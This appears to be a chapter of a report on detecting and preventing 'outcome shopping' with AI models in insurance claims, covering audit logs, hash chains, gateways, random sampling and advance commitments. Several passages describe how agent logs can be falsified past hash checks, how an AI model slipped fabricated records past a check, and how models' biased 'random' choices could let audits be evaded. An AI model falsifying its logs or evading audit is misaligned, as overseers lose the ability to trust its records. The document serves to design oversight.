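Pinning lets a reviewer repeat the run an insurer reported, but it doesn't reveal the runs the insurer left out. To find those, the reviewer needs an audit log, a record of runs that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. On the burst-pipe file, a complete log might show two runs that came out as "pay" and a third that came out as "deny", while the insurer's letter mentions only the third.

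### What the log needs to contain

Ordinary software logs are a poor substitute for audit logs. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), they are mainly for developers investigating faults, and nothing guarantees that they are complete. A program may record every error but skip runs that finished normally, including a run that returned "pay" and was then discarded.

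To expose outcome shopping, the log needs an entry for every run, with these details:

| Detail | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Claim number | Which runs belong to the same case |
| Time | The order of the runs, and how soon a rerun followed a "pay" |
| User | Whether a few employees account for most reruns |
| Fingerprint of the input | Whether someone changed the prompt or the file between runs |
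| Model version and settings | Whether someone switched models or effort levels |
| Full output | What the insurer discarded |
| Delivery | Whether the output reached the employee's screen |

The last detail protects honest employees. An employee who reruns a file because the screen froze hasn't seen the first answer, so they aren't choosing by outcome. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents and logs each decision. During deliberate crashes and slowdowns, the system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the requesting program and another 4,548 that arrived after the program had stopped waiting.

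The software should write each entry when the run happens, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) recommends, because an employee who writes up the file at the end of the day can leave runs out. If the insurer's software calls several vendors' models, the log has to cover all of them. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this requirement, which covers the outputs and version of each outside model.

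An international standard on AI logging is nearly finished, but it may not settle what to record. Under an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), organisations would choose which events to log according to risk. An insurer that had not considered outcome shopping a risk might log faults and cyberattacks but not discarded answers.

The decision letter should also give the run count, for example "three runs, of which two came out as 'pay'", because the policyholder can't search the log. The count has to cover every model and every wording of the prompt, or an employee could reset it by rephrasing the question.

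### Hash chains

A log is useful only if nobody can change it without being noticed. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. The fingerprint of the input in the table above is a hash of the prompt and the claim file.

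In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Real codes usually have 64 characters, but four are enough for an example.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02, run 1, "pay" | 0000 | 8f3a |
| 2 | 9:04, run 2, "pay" | 8f3a | c27d |
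| 3 | 9:05, run 3, "deny" | c27d | 41b9 |
| 4 | 9:20, letter sent, based on run 3 | 41b9 | e605 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "deny". Its code changes to, say, 19d0, but entry 3 still lists c27d as the previous code. Correcting entry 3 changes its own code, which then no longer matches the one listed in entry 4. Deleting entry 2 also leaves entry 3 listing a code that is no longer in the log. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the check caught every change, as the mathematics predicts.

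However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later code. They can also cut entries off the end, because the remaining links still match. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) acknowledges that its own check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. An employee with this control could delete each "pay" before making the next run and stop at the first "deny". The chain would then contain a single run and pass the check.

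Outside anchoring prevents this by giving the latest code to someone the insurer doesn't control, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service. If the regulator holds e605, the insurer has to produce a chain that leads to e605, so it can't change or remove any of the four entries. It can still alter entries made since the last anchor. Ten runs may take only minutes, so an insurer that anchors its log once a day has time to shop for an outcome and then rewrite the log. To close this gap, it would have to anchor each entry before the employee sees the answer.

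### Merkle trees

An ombudsman may need to check one run without seeing other policyholders' files. A Merkle tree makes this possible by combining codes in pairs. If the log has four entries, the software hashes each one to get codes A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Hashing AB and CD together produces a single code, the root, which the insurer anchors outside the company.

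To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the insurer supplies the entry along with D and AB. The ombudsman calculates C from the entry, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the anchored root. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 extra codes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports building and signing a tree of 100,000 records in about a tenth of a second.

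Beshane warns that an operator could show different people different versions of a log unless those people compare their copies or use an outside witness. In Du and Chen's system, parties such as the vendor, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root, so none of them can rewrite the record alone.

A Merkle proof shows that a run is in the log, but not that it is the only run for the claim. The proof for entry 3 would be just as valid if the tree also held nine other runs for the burst-pipe claim. To count the runs, the ombudsman has to search every entry for the claim number, or have someone independent do it.

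### Runs that never reach the log

None of these methods can show that the insurer logged every run. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the insurer runs the file once, gets "deny" and logs it. In the second, it gets "pay" four times without logging those runs, then gets "deny" and logs it. The log, its codes and its anchors are identical in both. A reviewer who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "The insurer made one run" would be wrong in the second, so the correct verdict is that the log can't settle how many runs there were.

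Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay*, using a program that runs a coding model and writes its own log. They gave the log a hash chain and made the program falsify 28 records as it wrote them. In 14, it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. All 28 passed the hash chain check. Careful reading didn't help detect the omissions either. One AI model called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. Another flagged 8 of the incomplete records, but also 11 of 14 honest ones.

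An employee can create the same gap by pasting the burst-pipe file into a chatbot on their phone. No entry is missing from the insurer's chain, because the insurer's software never handled the run. A company can do the same by opening an account with another vendor and not connecting it to the log.

The insurer can limit the value of such runs by requiring every letter to cite a logged run and match its output. The employee then can't use the "deny" from their phone, and each run on the official system still has only a 30% chance of "deny". But they can still use the phone to test different wordings. If they find one that produces "deny" 80% of the time, one logged run will usually be enough, and the run count of one in the letter will be accurate. Pinning can make this testing more effective, because with an exactly repeatable model that anyone can download, the employee could find an edit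 at home that gives "deny" every time.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from all of several incomplete lists. Suppose the claims software lists 900 runs, the office network lists 800, and 720 appear on both. The network recorded 80% of the runs on the software's list. If it also recorded 80% of all runs, there were 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 980, so about 20 are on neither.

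*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a version of this method, called capture-recapture, on AI agents whose logging software kept failing. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 tests, not counting 23 others set aside because of problems with the test itself. But in simulations where some kinds of action were about a fifth more likely to go missing, the range contained the true total only 19% of the time and was barely wider. Deliberately hidden runs are a bigger problem, because fifty runs on a phone would appear on neither of the insurer's lists and the estimate would stay at 1,000.

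### Closing part of the gap

An insurer can send all its runs through one gateway, a server that holds the only access keys to the models and saves a record of each answer before passing it on. Shaw's system works this way, and returns no answer if it can't save the record. In tests with crashes, full disks and broken connections, it received 155,946 requests, and every answer it returned had exactly one record. A version that answered before the record was on disk lost the records of seven decisions, and its hash chains still passed verification.

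A gateway works well against employees using company computers. Dai and colleagues blocked every other route out of their test system, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. But an insurer can't block an adjuster's phone, and an insurer that wants to shop for outcomes can build a second route that bypasses the gateway.

Vendor records let a reviewer check the insurer's log against a source the insurer doesn't control. Dai and colleagues retrieved a vendor's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that all matched an independent log exactly. A reviewer should compare the records in both directions. Runs that appear only in the vendor's records are ones the insurer left out, and runs that appear only in the insurer's log are invented, perhaps to make "deny" look like the usual answer. Each vendor record should also match only one entry in the insurer's log, or the insurer could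 list one genuine "deny" three times. In an adversarial test by Dai and colleagues, an AI model got all 35 of its fabrications past the check by reusing genuine sentences, then failed all 50 times once each sentence could count only once.

The reviewer still has to connect the vendor's records to the claim. Hashes won't find a reworded request, because even one extra space changes the hash. The gateway should therefore attach the claim number to every request. This method covers only the accounts the reviewer knows about. Vendors could in principle search all their customers' requests for the burst-pipe file, but that would mean looking through many strangers' conversations.

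To cover runs on accounts it doesn't know about, the insurer could make employees sign a statement that the log lists every run they made on the file, on any account. The signature wouldn't prove that the log is complete, but an employee who wanted to hide a run would have to lie about it. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated much less when they had to spell the cheating out, so a specific statement might deter some employees. Zhao recommends that organisations state what a claim covers, which records would settle it and who writes them. An employee could sign the statement "I ran this file once, on the company's system and nowhere else", which a single vendor record of another run could disprove.

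Penalties have to be large if hidden runs are hard to detect. If denying the burst-pipe claim saves the insurer $5,000 and the chance of getting caught is 2%, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to deter the insurer. For an adjuster who would gain a $50 bonus, it only has to exceed $2,500, so the threat of dismissal would probably be enough.

Reviewers also need a rule for missing logs. Zhao treats a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof of the violation it might have shown. This is fair to an insurer whose disk failed, but if the penalty for losing a log is lighter than the penalty for shopping, a dishonest insurer will delete the log.

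### Detecting selection from results alone

Without a complete log, a reviewer can find it very difficult to tell selected results from ordinary ones. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a study of explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision, such as earning €10,000 more. Several explanations can be true of the same applicant, so a lender can show the one about income and hide one showing that changing only the applicant's gender would also have changed the decision.

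The researchers used a model that predicts income from census data. They compared ordinary explanations with cherry-picked ones that never mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. In 25 of 100 comparisons, each averaged over 500 people, the cherry-picked explanations required fewer changes to a person's circumstances, even though avoiding these topics might be expected to make explanations worse by requiring more. Changing the random seed often made more difference than cherry-picking.

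An auditor did better when they knew the lender's stated rule for choosing explanations and could generate the alternatives. When the rule was to prefer the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases but eight in the first 100. A lender could still avoid detection by inspecting the explanations first and then stating a rule that favoured the one it wanted. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend setting the rules in advance, including which seeds to use.

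Widespread outcome shopping is easier to detect because it clearly raises the denial rate on unclear claims, but occasional shopping can look like chance variation. Running the model once on each of 100 claims as unclear as the burst pipe should produce about 30 denials, and chance typically moves that figure by four or five either way. Running five of those claims five times each, and keeping a denial whenever one appeared, would add fewer than three denials on average.

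A complete log lets the reviewer compare how often employees reran the model after each verdict. Suppose the first run was "pay" for 838 of 1,000 claims and "deny" for the other 162, and employees reran 84 of the "pay" verdicts but only 2 of the "deny" verdicts. If the verdict had no influence on reruns, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The insurer would have to explain the difference, which might come from something like extra checks on expensive claims.

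### Drawing a random sample

A reviewer can't examine every claim in detail and has to choose some at random. The insurer should first hand over a fixed list of all the claims it decided in the period. The list should come from its claims system, because the AI log would omit claims with no logged runs, and those may be the ones that most need review. The reviewer's software should then draw the sample. For each claim drawn, the reviewer can compare the letter, the log and the vendor's records.

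The sample has to be big enough to catch rare cases. If the insurer shopped on 2% of its claims, a sample of ten would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance, and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. The reviewer can improve these odds by sampling unclear and denied claims more heavily, since shopping for denials affects those most.

An AI agent should not draw the sample. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to a human reviewer. One of the models, GPT-6 Sol, chose mostly by the requests' identification numbers. It picked nine of the 1,008 requests in one batch, which was close to the target. In a new batch of 1,008, it picked 17 of the 18 requests whose identifiers fell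 in the lowest 1% of the possible range, and none of the other 990. An insurer that knew this could keep the claims it had resampled out of the audit by giving them high identifiers.

The other three models each chose between zero and four of the first 1,008 requests, mostly well below the target. When told not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, all four models chose none. But when the researchers attached a random number to each request, every model followed it at least 1,004 times out of 1,008. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code, where the people under review can't predict or influence them. A short program can then pick the claims without a model.

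### Storage, privacy and staff surveillance

Storing every output is cheap, since a million outputs of 5,000 tokens, or about 20,000 characters each, would take up roughly 20 gigabytes. The insurer already holds the claim file and needs only one copy of each version. Saving each entry before answering adds little time compared with how long a model takes to write thousands of tokens. In Beshane's tests, waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from about 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Shaw's system handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer on a laptop, a rate of five million a day.

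Privacy is a bigger problem, because claim files can contain addresses, bank details and medical information. Logging a hash instead of the document proves which version the model read without making another copy. But as Beshane points out, a hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. Adding a long secret random number before hashing prevents this. The insurer also has to keep the original document for as long as someone might appeal, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

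Outside records need similar limits. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only what the reviewer needs. To count runs, a vendor could keep the claim number, time, model version and verdict for years, and delete the full text much sooner.

The log also records how fast each adjuster works and how often they question the model's answers. Managers could use it to discipline slow staff, and adjusters who expect trouble over every rerun might stop making justified ones or make them on their personal phones. The insurer could replace names with codes and let an independent reviewer identify someone only after finding a suspicious pattern across many files. Monitoring personal phones would catch more hidden runs, but it would expose employees' private conversations to the insurer. Taking savings targets away from the people who run the model would reduce the motive for hidden runs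 without any monitoring.

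## Committing in advance to a fixed decision procedure

A complete audit log would let a reviewer count the runs on the burst-pipe file, but the employee could still gain from each extra run. Precommitment removes most of that gain. The insurer fixes its decision procedure before it sees any output, in a way others can check later, so only one result counts and nobody at the company picks it.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, worked out much of this before language models were in wide use. They wanted automated decisions to have procedural regularity, which means that an institution announces its rules and applies them consistently in each case. Kroll and colleagues break this down into four guarantees:

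- The institution used the same rule for every decision.
- It wrote the rule down in full before it knew whom it would be deciding about.
- A reviewer who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

Pinning makes decisions reproducible, but an employee who tries three seeds and records the one that gives "deny" still controls a choice that should be random. Kroll and colleagues warned that someone could rerun a program until its output suited them, and that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes.

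### Redesigning the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues applied these guarantees to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers about 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. Software puts the applicants in random order, and officials work down the list. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. If an official had disliked the first list and published a second instead, an outsider could not have detected the switch, even with the full source code. Kroll and colleagues don't claim that this happened. But some applicants suspected favouritism, and winners risked reprisals from people who thought the winners had secretly helped the United States.

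In 2011 the State Department drew winners for its diversity visa lottery twice. It had received almost 15 million petitions, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court. It posted the results on 1 May and cut off access to them four days later, after complaints about who had won. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) declared the results void because a computer error had made the selection unfair, and promised a new draw from the original entries. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) acknowledged that this caused a great deal of stress for people who thought they had won. The second draw wasn't outcome shopping, because the department announced both draws and gave a reason that applied to every entry, but applicants still had to trust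 that the second draw was fair.

Under the redesign, the department would publish a sealed copy of its software long before the draw, and a sealed copy of every application. It would take the seed from a source it didn't control, such as a public ceremony or numbers that applicants enter on their forms. The software, applications and seed together determine the winners, so a second draw would produce the same ones. The department would also publish a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the sealed software and applications led to the announced result. The proof would not reveal who had applied.

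The department could still enter invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the place to someone it favoured. Kroll and colleagues say this is hard to rule out, and point to methods from electronic voting. The lottery is currently paused, and in late October 2026 an appeals court let the government keep it paused during an appeal, as Rahman (2026) reported in *Green Card Update*.

### Sealing a document with a hash

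The technical name for a sealed copy is a cryptographic commitment. It works like a document in a sealed envelope, except that anyone can copy and publish it at almost no cost. One way to make a commitment uses a hash, the same kind of code that protects the entries in an audit log:

C = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the document, r is a long random number, H is the hash function and C is the commitment. Once the insurer has published C, it can't swap the document, because a different one would give a different C. When the insurer later reveals m and r, a reviewer can quickly check them by recomputing C.

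The random number stops people from guessing the contents, as it does with the hashed birth dates in an audit log. Stern, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* that if the random number is large enough, a guesser would have to try about as many possibilities as there are atoms in the Earth.

This secrecy lets an insurer commit to a prompt without showing it to claimants, who might otherwise write their claims to suit it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes using commitments in a similar way for secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they had done and prove that their actions were consistent, without revealing the targets of an investigation.

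The insurer could still refuse to open the commitment, or say that it had lost r. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could then assume the worst about the contents, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

### A protocol for the burst-pipe claim

The insurer could use commitments like this:

1. In March, it writes a procedure for water-damage claims and publishes a commitment to it. The procedure applies to claims that policyholders report from 1 April.
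2. In May, the policyholder reports the burst pipe and immediately gets a claim number. The insurer assembles the file and sends the policyholder a copy, so that they can object to missing or altered documents.
3. At 10:00 on the day of the decision, the insurer registers a commitment to the file with an outside body, such as the regulator. The entry shows the claim number openly, and the registrar accepts only one entry per claim.
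4. At noon, a public source publishes a random number, B. The procedure already named that source and time. The insurer's software calculates the seed as s = H(B ‖ claim number), shortened to the length the model accepts.
5. The insurer runs the model once with that seed and sends the policyholder the result.
6. If the policyholder appeals, the insurer gives the ombudsman the procedure, the file, the output and the random numbers that open both commitments. The ombudsman recomputes the commitments and the seed, reruns the model and compares the output with the letter.

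Nobody knows the seed until noon, and after that the employee can't change the file, the prompt or the model without breaking a commitment. So the chance of "deny" stays at 30%, however many times the employee runs the file. An insurer with a thousand claims a day could register them all with one Merkle root, as long as it also submitted the list of claim numbers.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What the chooser can still do |
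|---|---|---|
| Committing to the procedure before the claim arrives | Changing the prompt, model or effort level after seeing an answer | Search beforehand for a procedure that denies more claims |
| Registering the file | Editing the file after seeing an answer | Edit it during private trial runs before registration |
| Taking the seed from a later public number | Trying seeds and recording a convenient one | Estimate the chance of "deny" in private |
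| Allowing one entry per claim | Registering ten versions and revealing one | Close the claim and reopen it under a new number |
| Recomputing the result | Reporting an output that the procedure didn't produce | Hope that nobody checks |

The limit of one entry per claim matters because a commitment hides its contents. Without the limit, the employee could register ten slightly different files, wait for the public number, run all ten and reveal only one that came out as "deny". The employee could do the same with spare claim numbers, much as someone could use invented applicants in the visa lottery, so the policyholder should get the claim number on the day they report the claim.

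The employee could also get around the limit by cancelling an entry after noon and claiming to have found a typing error. Cancelling a single "pay" result and resubmitting the case would raise the chance of denial from 30% to 51%. The registrar should therefore keep cancelled entries and their results on the record.

Private trial runs before registration are harder to prevent. The employee can still test the file at home on a phone, with no log of the runs. They can't learn what the noon seed will produce, but they could rearrange the documents to improve the odds, or send the file to a strict human adjuster instead of the model. The insurer can limit this by having software assemble the file, setting a deadline for registration and sending every claim through the same process.

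The public seed gives no protection if the model makes no random draws. A credit model returns the same score every time, so a lender can learn the official result from one private run. The remaining safeguards are the early commitment to the procedure and the subject's check of the file. A lender could restore some uncertainty by using the public number to choose among several equally accurate models. This would also make the earlier hiring lottery between Juan's and Alice's models enforceable, because the employer couldn't draw again.

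The protocol also needs a model that accepts a seed and repeats its answers exactly, and many hosted models don't. If the insurer uses one that doesn't, it can still commit to the file, prompt, model version and number of runs, but the vendor's servers make the random draws, so a second request can produce a different answer. The insurer would need a gateway that allows only one request per registered claim, and the reviewer would need the vendor's records to confirm that no others were made.

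### Where the public number comes from

An institution shouldn't supply its own random numbers. An employee of the association that ran the American lottery game Hot Lotto installed software on the computer that controlled the draw, and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. Stern and colleagues describe a simpler fraud they call rerandomization, in which the organiser of a lottery films the draw twice and broadcasts only the film with the better result.

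The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publicly releases new random data every few minutes. The procedure has to specify the exact release time of the number it will use. If the insurer could choose the time afterwards, it could try about a dozen seeds from each hour of data.

Including the claim number in the seed also prevents what Kroll and colleagues describe as shopping for random values. If the software instead gave out the day's random numbers in the order employees ran the claims, an employee could work out that the third number would produce "deny" for the burst-pipe file and run that file third.

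Some people distrust the institute's source of random numbers because the National Security Agency has influenced its standards in the past. Physical draws can go wrong too. Stern and colleagues say the 1969 draft lottery, which drew balls marked with dates from an urn, favoured dates late in the year because they had gone in last. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources, including a number from the subject of the decision.

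Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) show in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* how parties who distrust each other can produce a random number together. They designed their method partly for Brazil, whose supreme court has refused to publish details of the software that assigns its cases. Suppose a court has ten eligible judges, numbered 0 to 9. The prosecutor picks 7, the defence lawyer 4 and the court 5. The total is 16, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 10, so judge 6 gets the case. If at least one of them picks at random, every judge has an equal chance, even if the other two collude.

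The last party to announce a number could choose it to get the judge they wanted. Each party therefore publishes a commitment to its number first, and nobody reveals a number until all the commitments have arrived. Anyone can then check the result by adding the numbers again. A party could still work out the result after seeing the other numbers and refuse to reveal its own. If the insurer and the policyholder drew the seed this way, the rules could treat the insurer's failure to reveal its number as a "pay" decision, so that it would gain nothing by claiming a computer failure.

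*An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (Boing Boing, 2012) describes a procedure for an authority that needs some secrecy. An airport security agency commits to a secret value, then someone rolls dice in public, and the value and the roll together determine which travellers the agency searches. Travellers can't predict the result without knowing the secret. Because the agency commits before the roll, it can't choose a secret that cancels out the dice. A traveller can later check that the agency followed the draw.

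### What the written procedure has to settle

A commitment to a vague procedure is worth little. If the document says that staff will use "an appropriate model", the employee can try several and still comply. For water-damage claims, the insurer might write:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Input | Every document received before registration, in date order, with no staff summaries |
| Model | One dated version, with its prompt, settings and software, and a named successor in case the vendor retires it |
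| Number of runs | Five |
| Combining the runs | The majority decides, but a person reviews any 3–2 split and sees all five outputs |
| Grounds for a rerun | A listed technical fault or a new document, with both results kept on file |
| Changes | The head of claims and the compliance officer must both agree, and changes apply only to claims reported at least 30 days after publication |

If the procedure calls for five runs, the software can derive a seed for each by adding the run number to the hash. All five results count toward the decision, so the employee can't discard any of them. Five runs on the burst-pipe file would cost about $1.16.

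The method of combining the runs can matter more than the number of runs. The table below uses the 30% chance for the burst-pipe file and the earlier example of 100 claims (70 clearly covered, 20 unclear and 10 clearly excluded).

| Rule | Chance of denying the burst-pipe claim | Expected denials in 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deny only if all five runs give "deny" | 0.2% | 7.8 |
| Follow the majority of five | 16% | 13.3 |
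| Follow a single run | 30% | 16.2 |
| Deny if any of five runs gives "deny" | 83% | 30.1 |

Referring 3–2 splits to a person would catch many of the close cases. The burst-pipe file would split that way 44% of the time, and a clearly covered claim about once in a thousand times. In all, about 9 of the 100 claims would go to a person. Referral wouldn't catch a mistake that the model repeats in every run.

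The restriction on changes stops the insurer from rewriting the procedure with a particular claim in mind. If changes took effect immediately, the insurer could look through pending claims before deciding what to change.

### Where an auditor needs a registered plan

Precommitment matters most when someone can choose among trained models. Chou and colleagues analyzed what an auditor could detect at increasing levels of access, for both soft manipulation (searching among honestly trained models) and hard manipulation (editing a finished model). They assumed that companies would be vague about their work but avoid outright lies, because the penalties for lying can be severe.

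| What the auditor has | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus the ability to test the model with chosen inputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus training data and code | Detected | Missed |
| The above, plus a plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor can use the data and code to detect that a model was edited, but not that it was selected from many honestly produced candidates. The auditor can object to a selected model only if the company registered in advance how it would search for one and the chosen model doesn't follow from that plan.

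A plan registered in advance has to determine a single model. A plan to train 600 specified candidates and use the one with the lowest prediction error does this unless there is a tie, but a plan to use any model within 1% of the best would let the company choose a different model for each applicant. A company could also run the whole search in secret and then register a plan it knows will select the model it wants.

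For a one-off analysis, such as DNA evidence or an expert's report, Chou and colleagues recommend registering the search plan, which takes little work because there is only one analysis. In the Hillary case, a plan could have fixed the program and the threshold for DNA peaks before anyone analysed the boy's fingernails. For models that companies update constantly, they doubt that registration will work, because even the model's objective may change unpredictably. They recommend keeping dated versions instead, or committing to a public general-purpose model with fewer settings to adjust.

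Deciding insurance claims falls somewhere between these two uses. The insurer's models change, but each claim needs only one decision, so the insurer can register the procedure that applies on the day of that decision without predicting next year's.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience of testing whether advance commitments work. A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, so researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can usually find a favourable one. Registration requires them to name it publicly before the trial starts.

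Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

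Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that wasn't the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the share of trials reporting success might have been similar to the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations for the fall. The later trials were about as likely to compare a drug with a placebo (64%, against 60% before), so the comparisons weren't noticeably tougher. Industry involvement was common after 2000, which should have produced more favourable results. But ordinary heart care had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Every trial switched to registration at about the same time, so its effect can't be separated from those of other changes. Kaplan and Irvin say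 they can't show that registration caused the fall.

Other comparisons found no such effect. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. It suggests that companies may have registered their most promising trials early. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in similar studies without preregistration, though the preregistered studies used larger samples.

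Registration can also fail because nobody enforces it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five endorsed a standard that requires authors to report the outcomes they had planned and declare any changes. Yet the articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Authors also added new outcomes and declared only 13.7% of them as new, leaving 365 undeclared, about five per trial.

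Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter they received. The 58 include trials that only left out a secondary outcome, and the team didn't judge whether any discrepancy would harm patients. But the journals left most of the departures uncorrected even though the plans were available.

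Later audits found similar problems in other fields. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found at least one major change to the main outcome in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, the main outcomes in 124 of 466 publications didn't match the registered ones at all, and only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a systematic review of 27 such studies found a median discrepancy rate of 31% for main outcomes.

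A stronger form of commitment seems to do better. In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and, before the results exist, agrees to publish the study. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* says that these reports tend to contain fewer positive findings. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the difference.

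An insurer's commitments would be much easier to enforce than a trial plan. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, because they had to compare descriptions written in different words. A computer can compare two hashes instantly, so the registrar could check every claim against its registration. Someone would still have to impose a consequence for a mismatch, such as treating the denial as invalid.

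In another respect, the insurer is harder to bind than researchers registering a trial. The researchers can't test which outcome will look best, because the patients' results don't exist yet. The burst-pipe file already exists when the insurer registers it, so anyone who has the file can run it through a model beforehand. The public random number makes the result unpredictable, but only the part that depends on the seed.

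### Rigidity, gaming and harsh procedures

Some insurance claims won't fit a fixed procedure. For example, a prompt about the policyholder's own pipes may produce nonsense if the water came through a neighbour's wall. The procedure can send unusual claims to a person, as long as someone identifies them from listed features before the model runs. If employees could declare a claim unusual after the model had answered "pay", they could shop for outcomes again.

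Rules that are too rigid also tempt people to ignore them. Kroll and colleagues describe American election officials who had to use certified voting software but often ran newer, uncertified versions because they wanted bug fixes or new features. An insurer therefore needs a quick way to make urgent corrections openly. The trial reporting standard also allows openly declared changes, and Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

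The insurer can also design the procedure to target a particular policyholder. It could set a stricter prompt for claims with a certain postcode, repair firm and type of pipe, a combination that might describe only one person. Kroll and colleagues warn that a corrupt tax authority could similarly guess what someone's return will contain and write its audit rules to match. Committing before claims arrive makes such targeting much harder, and a reviewer should question any rule that applies to very few people.

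The procedure could require the next version of the model, which nobody outside the vendor can have tried yet, so that the insurer can't test prompts until it finds a harsh one. The p-hacking experiment described earlier suggests that setups tuned to one model often fail on the next. But the insurer also couldn't check the new version's accuracy in advance, so it would need a trial period on closed claims before using it on open ones.

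Precommitment protects claimants least when the procedure favours the insurer in every case. An insurer that openly adopts the rule "deny if any of five runs gives 'deny'" gets the same 30 denials per 100 claims as one that secretly makes five runs and uses any denial it gets. The open rule has complete procedural regularity, but Kroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't make a rule good policy.

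The open rule is still easier to challenge than secret reruns. A regulator can test it on closed claims, see that it nearly doubles denials, and ban it for everyone at once. With secret reruns, each policyholder would have to discover and prove what happened to their own file. But a regulator must be able to read a rule to object to it, and a commitment hides its contents until someone opens it. The insurer should therefore publish the number of runs and how it combines them in plain text, and keep secret only the parts of the prompt that claimants could exploit.

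## When a second run is justified

An insurer that banned every second run would prevent outcome shopping, but would also have to stand by decisions it knew were based on the wrong file. Extra runs can be good practice even when nothing has gone wrong. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) advises lawyers and judges who use language models to try several models and prompts and to record their settings, because a very slight change in a prompt can reverse the answer. It also suggests asking a model for arguments a judge may have overlooked. A lawyer who follows this advice and reports every answer isn't outcome shopping.

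### Voting over several runs

If the insurer's fixed rule is to follow the majority of five runs, it denies the burst-pipe claim only when "deny" comes up at least three times. With a 30% chance per run, the probability of that is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 16%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three and exactly four of the five runs, respectively, can come out as "deny". Voting makes the insurer more consistent. Two policyholders with identical files would get different answers 42% of the time from single runs and 27% of the time from votes.

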